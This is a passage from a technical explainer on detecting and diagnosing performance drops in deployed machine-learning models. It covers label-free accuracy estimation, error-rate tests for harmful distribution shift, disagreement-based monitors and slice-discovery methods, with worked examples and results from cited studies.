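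Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple model with one reliable feature and one that is only sometimes related to the correct answer. In this model, ATC estimates accuracy exactly if only the strength of that relation changes, but overestimates it if the range of the reliable feature shrinks.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues point out that these tests used thousands of images per estimate, whereas a production window may contain only a few hundred requests. In their own tests on small windows of synthetic two-class data, average confidence often beat DoC and ATC, and the ranking of the methods varied greatly from case to case.

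Another approach uses agreement between models instead of confidence. For many kinds of shift, if you plot how often pairs of models agree on old data against how often they agree on new data, you get a straight line, and the models' accuracies fall on nearly the same line. An operator can fit the line without new labels and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, studied shifts where this pattern breaks down, such as random noise added to CIFAR-10 images. When they first adjusted the networks to the unlabelled noisy images, the average error of the accuracy estimates fell from 12.0 to 2.3 points. These estimates apply to the adjusted network, so an operator would have to deploy that one.

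### Gradual shifts and requests for labels

Small changes can add up and eventually make new data very different from the reference sample. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) therefore links each batch of requests to the one before it and carries the labels forward.

The links come from optimal transport, which matches two batches so as to minimize the total distance between matched requests. A request can be linked to several earlier ones. If 70% of a new claim's link weight goes to reference claims labeled "pay" and 30% to ones labeled "investigate", the method gives it a 70% chance of being a "pay" claim. Comparing these inherited labels with the classifier's answers gives an estimate of its accuracy.

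Conflicting labels also provide a measure of uncertainty. For this claim, the standard deviation of the classifier's correctness is √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.46. When this standard deviation averages more than 0.1 over a batch, the method sends the most uncertain requests to people for labeling. Koebler and colleagues allowed it to send half of the batch each time.

They tested the method on handwritten digits that rotated or moved a little further in each of 20 steps, with 200 images per step, and on photographs with seven kinds of gradual change. The average errors in percentage points were:

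| Test | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | Linked batches | Linked batches with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation up to 180° | 49.3 | 51.8 | 48.4 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| Digits, movement across the image | 38.4 | 40.9 | 31.1 | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| Photographs, average of seven changes | 9.5 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

Linking each batch directly to the reference sample was much less accurate, with an error of 21.9 points on the rotating digits. In simpler tests with two-dimensional data, labelling the most uncertain points kept uncertainty under the limit with 10 to 15 rounds, compared with 22 to 35 for points chosen at random.

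The researchers also trained a network to classify American yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1934 as male or female, then followed its accuracy from 1936 to 2013. Accuracy was nearly constant until 1966, dropped sharply and partly recovered by 1996. Koebler and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell partly because men's hairstyles around 1980 resembled women's around 1930. Only the linked batches reproduced the drop without new labels.

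The method's error bound adds a term for every step, so the estimate can become less reliable over time. The method also requires each step to be small, so it is poorly suited to a sudden drop in confidence.

### Calibrating each class separately

A model trained on very unequal classes is often overconfident about common ones and underconfident about rare ones. Temperature scaling can make the overall average correct while leaving both errors in place. Suppose a skin-lesion model gives these results on its reference sample:

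| Model's answer | Share of answers | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common lesion | 90% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Rare lesion | 10% | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On the reference sample, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.898 overall. If another hospital sends more unusual cases and half of the answers become "rare lesion", average confidence falls to 0.73, but accuracy falls only to 0.81 if the model is still as accurate within each row. Plain DoC also estimates an accuracy of 0.73, because average confidence equaled accuracy on the reference sample.

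Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, avoid this by making the correction separately for each predicted class j. Their version of DoC replaces each confidence c with

c − (average reference confidence for class j − reference accuracy for class j).

In the example, this subtracts 0.02 from the confidence of each "common lesion" answer and adds 0.18 to the confidence of each "rare lesion" answer, which gives the correct estimate of 0.81. The researchers also fit a separate temperature or ATC threshold for each class.

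They tested the approach on six tasks and 6,572 test settings. Three tasks were classification: skin lesions from different institutions, and versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with very unequal classes. The others were to outline brain lesions, the prostate or parts of the heart in MRI scans. The results below are average errors in percentage points:

| Estimated measure | One correction for all classes | Separate corrections |
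|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, classification, DoC | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| Accuracy, classification, ATC | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Accuracy, classification, ATC after temperature scaling | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| F1, classification, average of methods | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| F1, heart scans, average of methods | 12.9 | 4.7 |
| F1, brain and prostate scans, average of methods | 15.4 | 4.7 |

The gains were largest for the scans, where most pixels are background and a single correction mainly fits the background. Averaging several class-wise estimates reduced the error in estimating classification accuracy to 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. The researchers chose a different combination for each task, so a new user may see a smaller benefit.

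Large errors remained in some cases. When the test data contained only the two rarest classes of CIFAR-10, separate corrections reduced the error only from 27.0 to 21.7 points. The average error for precision in classification was still 27 points. Li and colleagues designed the method for changes in how hospitals acquire images, such as a new scanner. They advise checking a small labelled sample when a shift may have changed how confidence relates to correctness.

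### Why no method works for every shift

All of these methods depend on an assumption about the missing labels. If two situations produce the same inputs and confidences but different correct answers, a method that uses only the inputs and confidences must give the same estimate for both. If accuracy is 0.90 in one and 0.70 in the other, that estimate is wrong by at least 0.10 in at least one of them.

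Suppose an operator knows everything about the old data, including the labels, and everything about the new inputs. Garg and colleagues proved that this determines an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if the assumptions about the shift allow just one possible P(Y | X) for that data. A method that is right under covariate shift can therefore be wrong under label shift.

Suppose a clinic's model diagnoses flu if a patient has a fever and a cold otherwise. In the reference sample, 20% of patients have flu, and 80% of flu patients and 10% of cold patients have a fever. Overall, 24% of patients have a fever, and the model is right 88% of the time. The share with a fever then rises to 45%. There are at least two possible explanations:

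- **Label shift.** A flu epidemic has begun, and fever is as common within each illness as before. Half of the patients must now have flu, because 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.45. The model's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.85.
- **Covariate shift.** A neighbouring clinic has started sending over its patients with fevers, and a patient with a fever is as likely to have flu as before. That probability is 0.16/0.24, or 67%, and a patient without a fever has a cold with probability 95%. The model's accuracy is 0.45 × 0.67 + 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.82.

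The clinic's unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which estimate is right. The clinic could find out from news of an epidemic or of the other clinic's decision.

Concept shift can defeat every method in this section at once. Suppose the insurer's classifier approves all claims for water damage, which make up 20% of the total, and 95% of these approvals are correct. The insurer then decides to investigate every water-damage claim. As with the shop's broken parcels, the inputs and confidences stay the same. All the classifier's answers on water damage are now wrong, and its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.90 − 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.71. The estimates are:

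| Method | Estimated accuracy | Why it misses the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.93 | The confidences are the same |
| DoC | 0.90 | Average confidence hasn't fallen |
| ATC | 0.90 | The same share of claims is below the threshold |
| CBPE, calibrated on the reference sample | 0.90 | The calibration uses the old rule |
| Importance weighting | 0.90 | Every weight is 1 |
| Linked batches | About 0.90 | New claims inherit labels from the old rule |
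| Class-wise calibration | 0.90 | The corrections use the old rule |
| True accuracy | 0.71 | |

The linked batches wouldn't trigger a request for labels either, because their uncertainty comes from conflicts among inherited labels and the new rule creates no such conflicts. Even if the method did trigger a request, it would select the claims with the most conflict, which might include few about water damage. A random sample of 100 would include about 20 water damage claims.

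Operators can estimate accuracy more precisely by combining a small labelled sample with unlabelled requests. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, use the scores of several classifiers on the same cases. Their method estimates how the scores are distributed within each true class, then uses this to estimate how likely each unlabelled case is to belong to each class. With 20 to 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the errors in its performance estimates were on average 5.1 times smaller than with the labelled cases alone. The method assumes both sets come from the same distribution, so the insurer would need labels from claims decided under the new rule.

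## How can a harmful shift be told from a harmless one?

A shift is harmful only if it makes the model's errors more frequent or more serious, and many shifts do neither. A change in the mix of inputs lowers accuracy only if it increases the share of inputs on which the model is less accurate. If the insurer's classifier is right about 90% of website claims and 90% of app claims, customers moving from the website to the app won't change its accuracy, though a two-sample test would still flag the shift.

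Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that alarms should distinguish whether a shift is harmful, rather than whether it is a covariate shift or a label shift. In one example, the share of one class drops from 70% to 30%, but the two classes are so different that a model trained on the old data can still distinguish them. If the classes overlap, a label shift can raise or lower the error rate, depending on the class shares in the training data.

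They also ran conformal martingales, the betting tests described earlier, on two slow drifts. One class made up 25% of the original data. In the harmless drift, its share rose from 10% to 45%, and in the harmful drift, it rose from 50% to 85%. The martingales behaved much the same in both cases, even though they used a score calculated from the correct answers.

### A test on the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test the error rate directly, using labels as they arrive:

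1. On a labelled reference sample, calculate an upper limit U for the model's normal error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable rise.
3. After each new label, or each batch of late ones, calculate a lower limit L for the error rate since monitoring began.
4. Raise an alarm if L > U + ε.

The lower limit is anytime-valid: the probability that it ever exceeds the true error rate is at most δ₁. The upper limit is too low with probability at most δ₂. A false alarm requires at least one of these two mistakes, so

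P(ever raising an alarm, if the rise is within the tolerance) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂.

The shop's new rule on broken parcels, for example, raised the error rate from 12% to 26%. Suppose the reference sample has 1,000 labelled messages and the upper limit is 14.5%. That is 2.5 percentage points above 12%, about the margin Podkopaev and Ramdas got from 1,000 cases in a simulation. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the alarm goes off when the lower limit passes 19.5%. If δ₁ is 2.5%, even an ideal test would need about 300 labels on average to set off the alarm.

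Because the reference sample is uncertain, the alarm can miss a harmful shift. A true error rate of 18% is more than five points above normal, but it is below 19.5%, so the alarm might never go off. A larger reference sample narrows the range of error rates that can be missed this way. The operator can also set a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 20%, which needs no reference sample.

The method works for any penalty with a known maximum, so a hospital could count a missed haemorrhage as ten times worse than a false alarm. It also works if the data keep drifting, but L is then a limit for the average error rate since monitoring began, which responds slowly to a late change. If the shop had already collected 2,000 labels at the normal error rate of 12%, the average would reach 19.5% only after another 2,300 labels at 26%.

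One remedy is to start a new test at every label, as with the bets described earlier. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the first false alarm comes after at least 1/δ labels on average, or 1,000 labels when δ is 0.001. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reports that the expected delay is shorter when average loss rises more, so the most harmful shifts set off the alarm soonest.

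Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their test on a network trained on clean handwritten digits. They fed the network batches of 50 images, some blurred, crossed with zigzag lines or moved within the frame, and repeated each test 50 times with a tolerance of 10%. Only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although to a person it is arguably the mildest of the changes.

In another experiment, a model gave each CIFAR-10 photograph a set of possible labels meant to contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. When a shortfall of up to five percentage points was tolerated, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. Raising the target to 95% made the sets larger, and fog then did less harm. Whether a shift is harmful can therefore depend on the requirements the operator sets.

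### Adding machine-made labels

Human labels are expensive, but a second model can label every request cheaply. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of true labels to correct the second model's labels.

Suppose the shop has 1,600 recent messages, and a larger language model sorts all of them. Its answers differ from the classifier's on 12% of 1,500 messages that nobody has checked, so the predicted error rate is 12%. The shop's staff check the other 100. On these, the predicted error rate is 13%, but the classifier is actually wrong about 18%. The machine-made labels have missed five points' worth of errors, so the corrected estimate is

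12% + (18% − 13%) = 17%.

If the staff choose their messages at random, the predicted error rate has the same expected value in both groups, so the two predictions cancel out on average, leaving the true error rate. Bad machine-made labels can make the estimate noisier but cannot bias it.

The method can also give the predictions a weight η:

estimate = η × 12% + 18% − η × 13%.

A weight of 0 ignores the machine-made labels and gives 18%, while a weight of 1 gives 17%. With n checked and N unchecked messages, the weight that minimises the noise is

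η = Cov(true error, predicted error) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(predicted error)).

Suppose 10 of the 100 checked messages are both true errors and predicted errors. The best weight is then about 0.63. The standard error is 3.8 percentage points with the staff's labels alone, 3.4 with a weight of 1 and 3.1 with the best weight. Without the language model, the shop would need to check about 150 messages to get the standard error down to 3.1 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate the weight only from earlier batches, because a weight chosen from the current labels could bias the estimate.

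The corrected estimate then replaces the plain error rate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, with the same kind of guarantee. In the experiments, one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases arrived at each step. The researchers accepted a 25% probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is high for an operator who has to act on every alarm. They gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs until the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only test at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm.

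They also monitored a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with machine-made labels and 530 without. The gain depended on which model made the labels. With a fixed weight of 1, the weakest model brought the alarm forward only to step 528, and GPT-4.1 to step 461. Adjusting the weight moved these alarms to steps 509 and 450.

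Machine-made labels can delay an alarm. With a weight of η, each estimate can fall between −η and 1 + η instead of between 0 and 1, and the anytime-valid limit has to allow for this wider range. Zhang and colleagues show that the method is faster only if the reduction in noise outweighs the effect of the wider range.

### Disagreement between models

An operator without new labels can compare several models that fit the old data equally well. Suppose every patient in a clinic's records had either both a fever and a cough or neither. The rules "fever means flu" and "cough means flu" make the same predictions on those records. If more patients arrive with both symptoms, a two-sample test detects a shift, but the rules still agree. If patients arrive with a fever and no cough, the rules disagree about every one of them, so one rule must be wrong each time.

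If two models disagree on 30% of requests, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one model is wrong on 15% or more. That model may not be the deployed one. For example, if fever does indicate flu, a clinic that uses the fever rule has lost no accuracy, and the alarm is false.

Detectron, a method from 2023, fine-tunes extra models at monitoring time so that they disagree on the new requests while still fitting the training data. This takes a lot of computation, and the operator has to keep the training data, which privacy rules may forbid in a hospital. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* introduces D3M, or disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring, to avoid both problems. It has three stages:

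1. **Train.** Engineers give the network a last layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The model's answer is the class with the highest average probability over that range.
2. **Calibrate.** They draw m inputs from familiar data held out of training. For each input they draw 5,000 sets of scores and use each set's probabilities to pick a class at random. This gives 5,000 alternative lists of answers. They record the highest share of answers in any list that differ from the model's own, then repeat the process 1,000 times.
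3. **Deploy.** They make the same calculation on m recent requests. An alarm goes off if the result is above 90% of the recorded values, for a false alarm rate of 10%.

D3M's implementation is closer to a confidence monitor than to a comparison of separate models. It draws the scores for each request independently, and most of the experiments used the probabilities without temperature scaling. In that case, the probability that a randomly picked answer differs from the model's answer is one minus the model's confidence. The expected disagreement is therefore 9% when average confidence is 0.91 and 26% when it is 0.74. The highest of 5,000 disagreement values is larger than the average, but it depends on the same confidences. The paper doesn't compare D3M with a simple test on average confidence, which might do about as well.

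### What the guarantees for D3M cover

The paper's guarantees apply to an idealised, two-class version of the method that assumes no concept shift and searches every model of a given type with a low error rate on the old data. If no such model disagrees with the deployed one more than before, the false alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the amount of training data. If the highest disagreement rises, the method detects the shift with high probability given enough requests, and larger rises require fewer. But if the shift is harmful and the highest disagreement doesn't rise, the detection rate is at most about the false alarm rate. This failure is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

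These guarantees concern disagreement, not errors. The paper's lemma meant to connect the two requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's error rate on the old data and κ is the most that the probability of any set of inputs can change. The inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so disagreement can rise by at most κ, and no real shift can meet the condition. Disagreement can also rise while the deployed model stays accurate, as it does for the patients with a fever and no cough.

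### How well D3M detected harmful shifts

The researchers tested D3M on heart patients from other hospitals, on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 and on tissue slides from another hospital. All three shifts reduce accuracy, so a higher detection rate is better. The last column gives results for the test on softmax probabilities, which was included in the earlier comparison of two-sample tests.

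| Data | Requests | D3M | Detectron | Softmax test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Heart disease | 50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 50 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

With 200 requests, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifts on all three datasets. With few requests, its results varied widely between training runs. On the heart data with 50 requests, the standard deviation was 0.33.

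An operator will probably get somewhat worse results. The researchers counted only runs whose false alarm rate on familiar data was below 10%, and kept starting new runs until they had ten that qualified. They also chose D3M's settings partly by how often it detected the shift, which an operator can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

D3M was tested on hospital records with a model that predicted which patients would die within 14 days, using data on more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. When trained on records from before 2018, the model lost little or no performance in any half-year up to the end of 2021, so the shift over time was harmless, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other methods. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data. Performance dropped clearly as the share of older patients grew.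 All the methods detected the larger shifts, so D3M's advantage on the hospital data was that it raised fewer false alarms.

### Five networks that check a haemorrhage detector

Hospitals often can't retrain a model's last layer or even see its confidence. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) examines a commercial product, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The product marks suspicious slices and answers yes or no, without a probability.

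The researchers trained five networks of different designs to do the same job, using 18,370 labelled scans from a public collection. Each network gives its own yes or no, and the number that agree with the product indicates how far a radiologist should trust its answer:

| Product's answer | Networks that agree | Confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 5 | Increased |
| Haemorrhage | 3 or 4 | Unchanged |
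| Haemorrhage | 0 to 2 | Decreased |
| No haemorrhage | 5 | Increased |
| No haemorrhage | 1 to 4 | Unchanged |
| No haemorrhage | 0 | Decreased |

They tested the system on 2,919 stored scans from their own institution. All five networks agreed with the product on 1,617 scans, and the product was correct on 91% of these but only 65% of the rest. Agreement was highest for large haemorrhages and clearly normal brains, and lower for small haemorrhages and for calcium deposits or tumours that looked like blood.

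However, the product was sometimes wrong even when all five networks agreed with it. All five repeated 138 of its 592 errors, or 23%. The published counts imply that 117 of these were missed haemorrhages. In those cases, the system would have encouraged a radiologist to be more confident in a wrong answer.

Fang and colleagues also estimated what would happen if radiologists took a second look at every scan with decreased confidence and always corrected the errors. They counted a second look at a correct answer as a false alarm. The results depended on how common haemorrhages were:

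| Scans with a haemorrhage | Accuracy gain, "haemorrhage" answers | False alarms | Accuracy gain, "no haemorrhage" answers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The gains are relative to the product's accuracy without the networks. The second look helped most when the product reported a haemorrhage where haemorrhages are rare, because many of those reports were wrong. When the product reported no haemorrhage there, it was already right about 98% of the time, and the second look's false alarms outweighed the gain.

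The networks also need many labelled scans for each new task, although the benefit of adding more levelled off after about 10,000. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), adds that performance differed between genders, age groups and racial groups.

The 2025 study tested the system on individual scans but did not test whether it detects a shift. Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could detect one by tracking agreement over days or weeks. All five networks agreed on 55% of the test scans. If that share fell to 40% and accuracy stayed the same at each level of agreement, the product's overall accuracy would fall from 80% to about 76%. If a new scanner caused the product and the networks to make the same errors, agreement would stay high and the hospital would not notice the problem.

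### What each method needs and misses

| Method | New labels | Other data | Access to the model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the error rate | Yes | Labelled reference sample | Answers only | Late or brief rises, and groups without labels |
| Test with machine-made labels | A few in each batch | Labelled reference sample and a labelling model | Answers only | The same |
| Detectron | No | Training data | Ability to fine-tune copies | Concept shift |
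| D3M | No | Held-out familiar inputs | Ability to train the last layer | Concept shift and confident errors |
| Five extra networks | No | Thousands of labelled cases for the same task | Answers only | Concept shift and errors that all the networks share |

An operator without routine labels can use disagreement as a signal to start checking answers by hand, but must also check random answers constantly to catch a change like the new rule on broken parcels. At 400 e-mails an hour, the shop would get 25 labels an hour by checking one message in 16, the proportion Zhang and colleagues used. The shop would then need at least 12 hours on average to collect enough labels to detect the new rule.

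## Which requests are responsible for the fall?

A fall in average confidence may affect all requests equally, or it may come from one app version, one country or one server. To find out, an operator divides the requests into slices (groups that share a property) and compares each slice with the same slice in the reference sample. This works only for properties that the system recorded or the operator can work out from the stored inputs.

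### What to log with each request

| What to log | What the operator can check with it |
|---|---|
| Time | When the fall began and what happened just before it |
| Input, or a fingerprint of it | Whether the same input now gets a different confidence |
| Values that reached the model | Whether the pipeline altered the input on the way |
| Probability of every class | Top probability, margin and entropy |
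| Model and software versions | Whether the fall follows a release |
| Region, language, device and customer | Whether the fall affects only some users |
| Server and type of chip | Whether the fall affects only some machines |

A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the input. Identical inputs produce identical codes, so the shop can recognise a repeated message and compare the model's confidence on it before and after an update without keeping the customer's words. But changing one letter produces a completely different code, so fingerprints can't show which messages are similar. To find similar messages or run them through the model again, the shop needs the full text of at least a random sample, as far as privacy rules allow.

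Storing only low-confidence requests would save space, but the operator would have nothing to compare them with. If 60% of the stored requests came from the mobile app, the app might have a problem, or it might send 60% of all requests.

### Traffic mix and changes within slices

Suppose the shop's average confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.78, and the log shows this:

| Slice | Share before | Share now | Confidence before | Confidence now |
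|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 80% | 60% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mobile | 20% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| All requests | 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Mobile requests have become more common, and the model has become less confident about them. To separate the two effects, let w and c be a slice's old share and old average confidence, and w′ and c′ the new ones. The overall average was Σ w × c and is now Σ w′ × c′. Adding and subtracting Σ w′ × c gives

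change = Σ (w′ − w) × c + Σ w′ × (c′ − c).

The sum containing w′ − w is the effect of the traffic mix, and the sum containing c′ − c is the effect of changes within slices:

mix = (0.60 − 0.80) × 0.90 + (0.40 − 0.20) × 0.80 = −0.02

within slices = 0.60 × 0 + 0.40 × (0.60 − 0.80) = −0.08.

The mix accounts for 0.02 of the fall and lower confidence on mobile for 0.08.

The individual mix terms, −0.18 for web and +0.16 for mobile, are misleading because they make it look as if the growth in mobile traffic raised confidence. Subtracting the old overall average of 0.88 from each c corrects this without changing the total, since the changes in share add up to zero. The terms then become −0.004 for web and −0.016 for mobile. With this correction, mobile accounts for 0.096 of the total fall of 0.10.

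The split also depends on the baseline. The formula above measures the mix effect at the old confidences and the within-slice effect at the new shares. It is also correct to use the new confidences and the old shares, which gives 0.06 for the mix and 0.04 for mobile. The 0.04 is how much the mobile problem would have lowered average confidence if mobile's share of traffic had stayed at 20%. Mobile now has 40%, so repairing the problem today would raise the average by 0.08. An operator deciding what to repair should therefore use the new shares.

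The split also depends on the reference sample. If mobile already had 40% of the traffic on an ordinary weekend, with the same confidences as in the original reference sample, a comparison with that weekend shows a fall of 0.08 and no mix effect.

A fall in confidence within a slice may result from a change in the mix of smaller groups inside it. Suppose average confidence is 0.85 for the old version of the mobile app and 0.55 for the new one. If the new version's share of mobile requests rises from one sixth to five sixths, average mobile confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.60, even though the average for each version hasn't changed. If nobody has altered the model or the serving system, every fall results from a change in the mix of requests. Operators can keep dividing the worst slice until they reach a group small enough to investigate.

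### Searching the recorded fields

With ten recorded fields of five values each, there are 50 single-value slices, 1,125 combinations of two values and 15,000 combinations of three. Programs such as DivExplorer and SliceLine search them using frequent itemset mining, according to *VISLIX* (2025). This technique saves work by skipping rare groups. If fewer than 1% of requests come from Portugal, fewer than 1% come from mobile users in Portugal, so the program doesn't have to check that combination.

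These programs search for slices where a model does badly, but such a slice isn't necessarily responsible for a fall. For example, the model's confidence may always have been low on Spanish messages. An operator should therefore rank slices by how much they contribute to the change, using the formula above.

A search through thousands of slices will also find some that look bad by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check called JANUS. It works on labelled examples, which the researchers divide into a discovery set and a holdout set:

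1. For each property, such as "long question", calculate the difference between the error rates of examples with and without it.
2. Shuffle the property among the discovery examples many times and recalculate, to find out how large a difference chance can produce.
3. Keep the properties whose real differences are large compared with the shuffled ones.
4. Report a property only if the holdout examples show a difference in the same direction of at least ten percentage points.

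The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions that required it to look up codes in linked tables. It got 65% wrong when the question needed a long chain of lookups, and 7.5% wrong otherwise. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of which also involved long chains. JANUS confirmed no patterns on two public sets of questions, although SliceLine had found groups with high error rates in them.

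Those groups may still have been real, because in simulations with similarly small samples, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, combined with the same holdout check, confirmed the same six patterns and gave fewer false reports. An operator can apply either method to confidence instead of errors. Every request has a confidence, so the samples can be much larger.

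### Searching without recorded fields

*BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that searching recorded fields fails if nobody recorded the relevant one. For example, a shop that doesn't log the language of its messages can't find a problem with Spanish ones this way. Slice discovery methods instead look for groups of inputs with similar embeddings.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for a region of the embedding space where the model does badly. An input with embedding x gets the weight

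k = max(1 − τ × ‖x − μ‖², 0),

where μ is the centre of the region and τ controls its size. The method moves and resizes the region to maximise the weighted average of the model's penalties. A minimum total weight prevents it from shrinking to a few mistakes. On Amazon reviews, a model that had learned from English sentences turned out to misclassify reviews in Spanish. Simply reading the reviews with the highest penalties would have been less useful, because most of those had wrong labels. An operator without labels could use entropy in place of the penalty.

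Domino, a method from the following year, groups inputs that have similar embeddings, the same correct answer and the same prediction. For images it uses CLIP, which gives pictures and phrases comparable embeddings, so it can also label each group with the closest phrase. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested it on 1,235 cases with a known bad slice. Some slices were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and some broke a pattern the model relied on. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On everyday images, its top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

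Later studies usually report precision at ten, the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice that belong to the planted one. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each image to its nearest neighbours and look for a group with high penalties and many links inside it. They compared their method, MCSD, with three others on 886 cases:

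| Method | Broken pattern | Rare in training | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |

Even with the best method, about four to five of the ten images did not belong to the planted slice.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups a model's mistakes by the concepts the model predicted for them. The method requires a model that first predicts concepts people can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then chooses a class using only those concepts. In a task that involved adding two handwritten digits, the grouping revealed that the model often read a 3 on the right as a 2. The paper reports precision of 78 to 100% on four datasets, compared with 41 to 86% for Domino on the same models.

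These results probably overstate how well the method would find an unexpected fault. The concepts already included the properties that defined the planted slices, such as the background behind a bird, whereas an operator would have to think of the right concept in advance.

The tests are also easier than real faults in other ways. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) found that methods do better when a model has only one planted fault. Precision at ten also doesn't measure how much of the bad slice the method found. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers avoid measuring this because the result depends heavily on how they match discovered slices to planted ones.

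### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Most slice discovery methods return a group of examples, and a person has to work out what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detector did badly. A student might write, for example, that it missed broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on these new photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

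| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as all descriptions of groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a method designed to find errors may pick out the few failures among photographs of a kind the model usually handles well. The photographs would then share a clear pattern that isn't the reason for the errors. Three students described each group, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only a quarter of the groups from the two methods.

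An operator should therefore test a description on requests that the search did not select. If the problem seems to be Spanish messages, the shop can compare the average confidence for all Spanish messages in the production window with the average for all those in the reference sample.

### Describing the difference in words

Language models can suggest how a production window differs from the reference sample. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) draws one text at random from each set and scores a suggestion, such as "is longer", by how often it correctly identifies which text came from which set, so 50% is no better than guessing. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) also uses one model to propose differences and another to check them on individual texts. VisDiff, from *Describing Differences in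 Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023), applies the approach to images. It captions the images, uses a language model to suggest differences between the two sets of captions, and ranks the suggestions with CLIP.

VisDiff captions a random sample of images, so it can miss a difference that affects only a few. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of image sets. In one pair, both sets contained photographs of dogs, but one also included surfboards and the other motorcycles. Across the tests, the distinguishing object appeared in about 5 to 50% of the images.

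LatentDiff finds differences between the old and new images in two ways. The first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Many of these numbers correspond to a recognisable concept, such as surfboards, so the method can compare how often each concept appears in the two sets. The second trains a classifier to tell old images from new ones and captions only the ten images that the classifier scores as most typical of each set. GPT-5-mini then compares the captions.

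The researchers scored the suggestions by how close they were in meaning to the true object, with 1 being a perfect match. VisDiff averaged 0.30, the classifier route 0.47, the autoencoder route 0.55 and the best combination of the two routes 0.68. The autoencoder's score counts only the best of five suggestions, so an operator would still have to work out which one was right. On the same hardware, the autoencoder route took about an hour and VisDiff took 5.4 hours.

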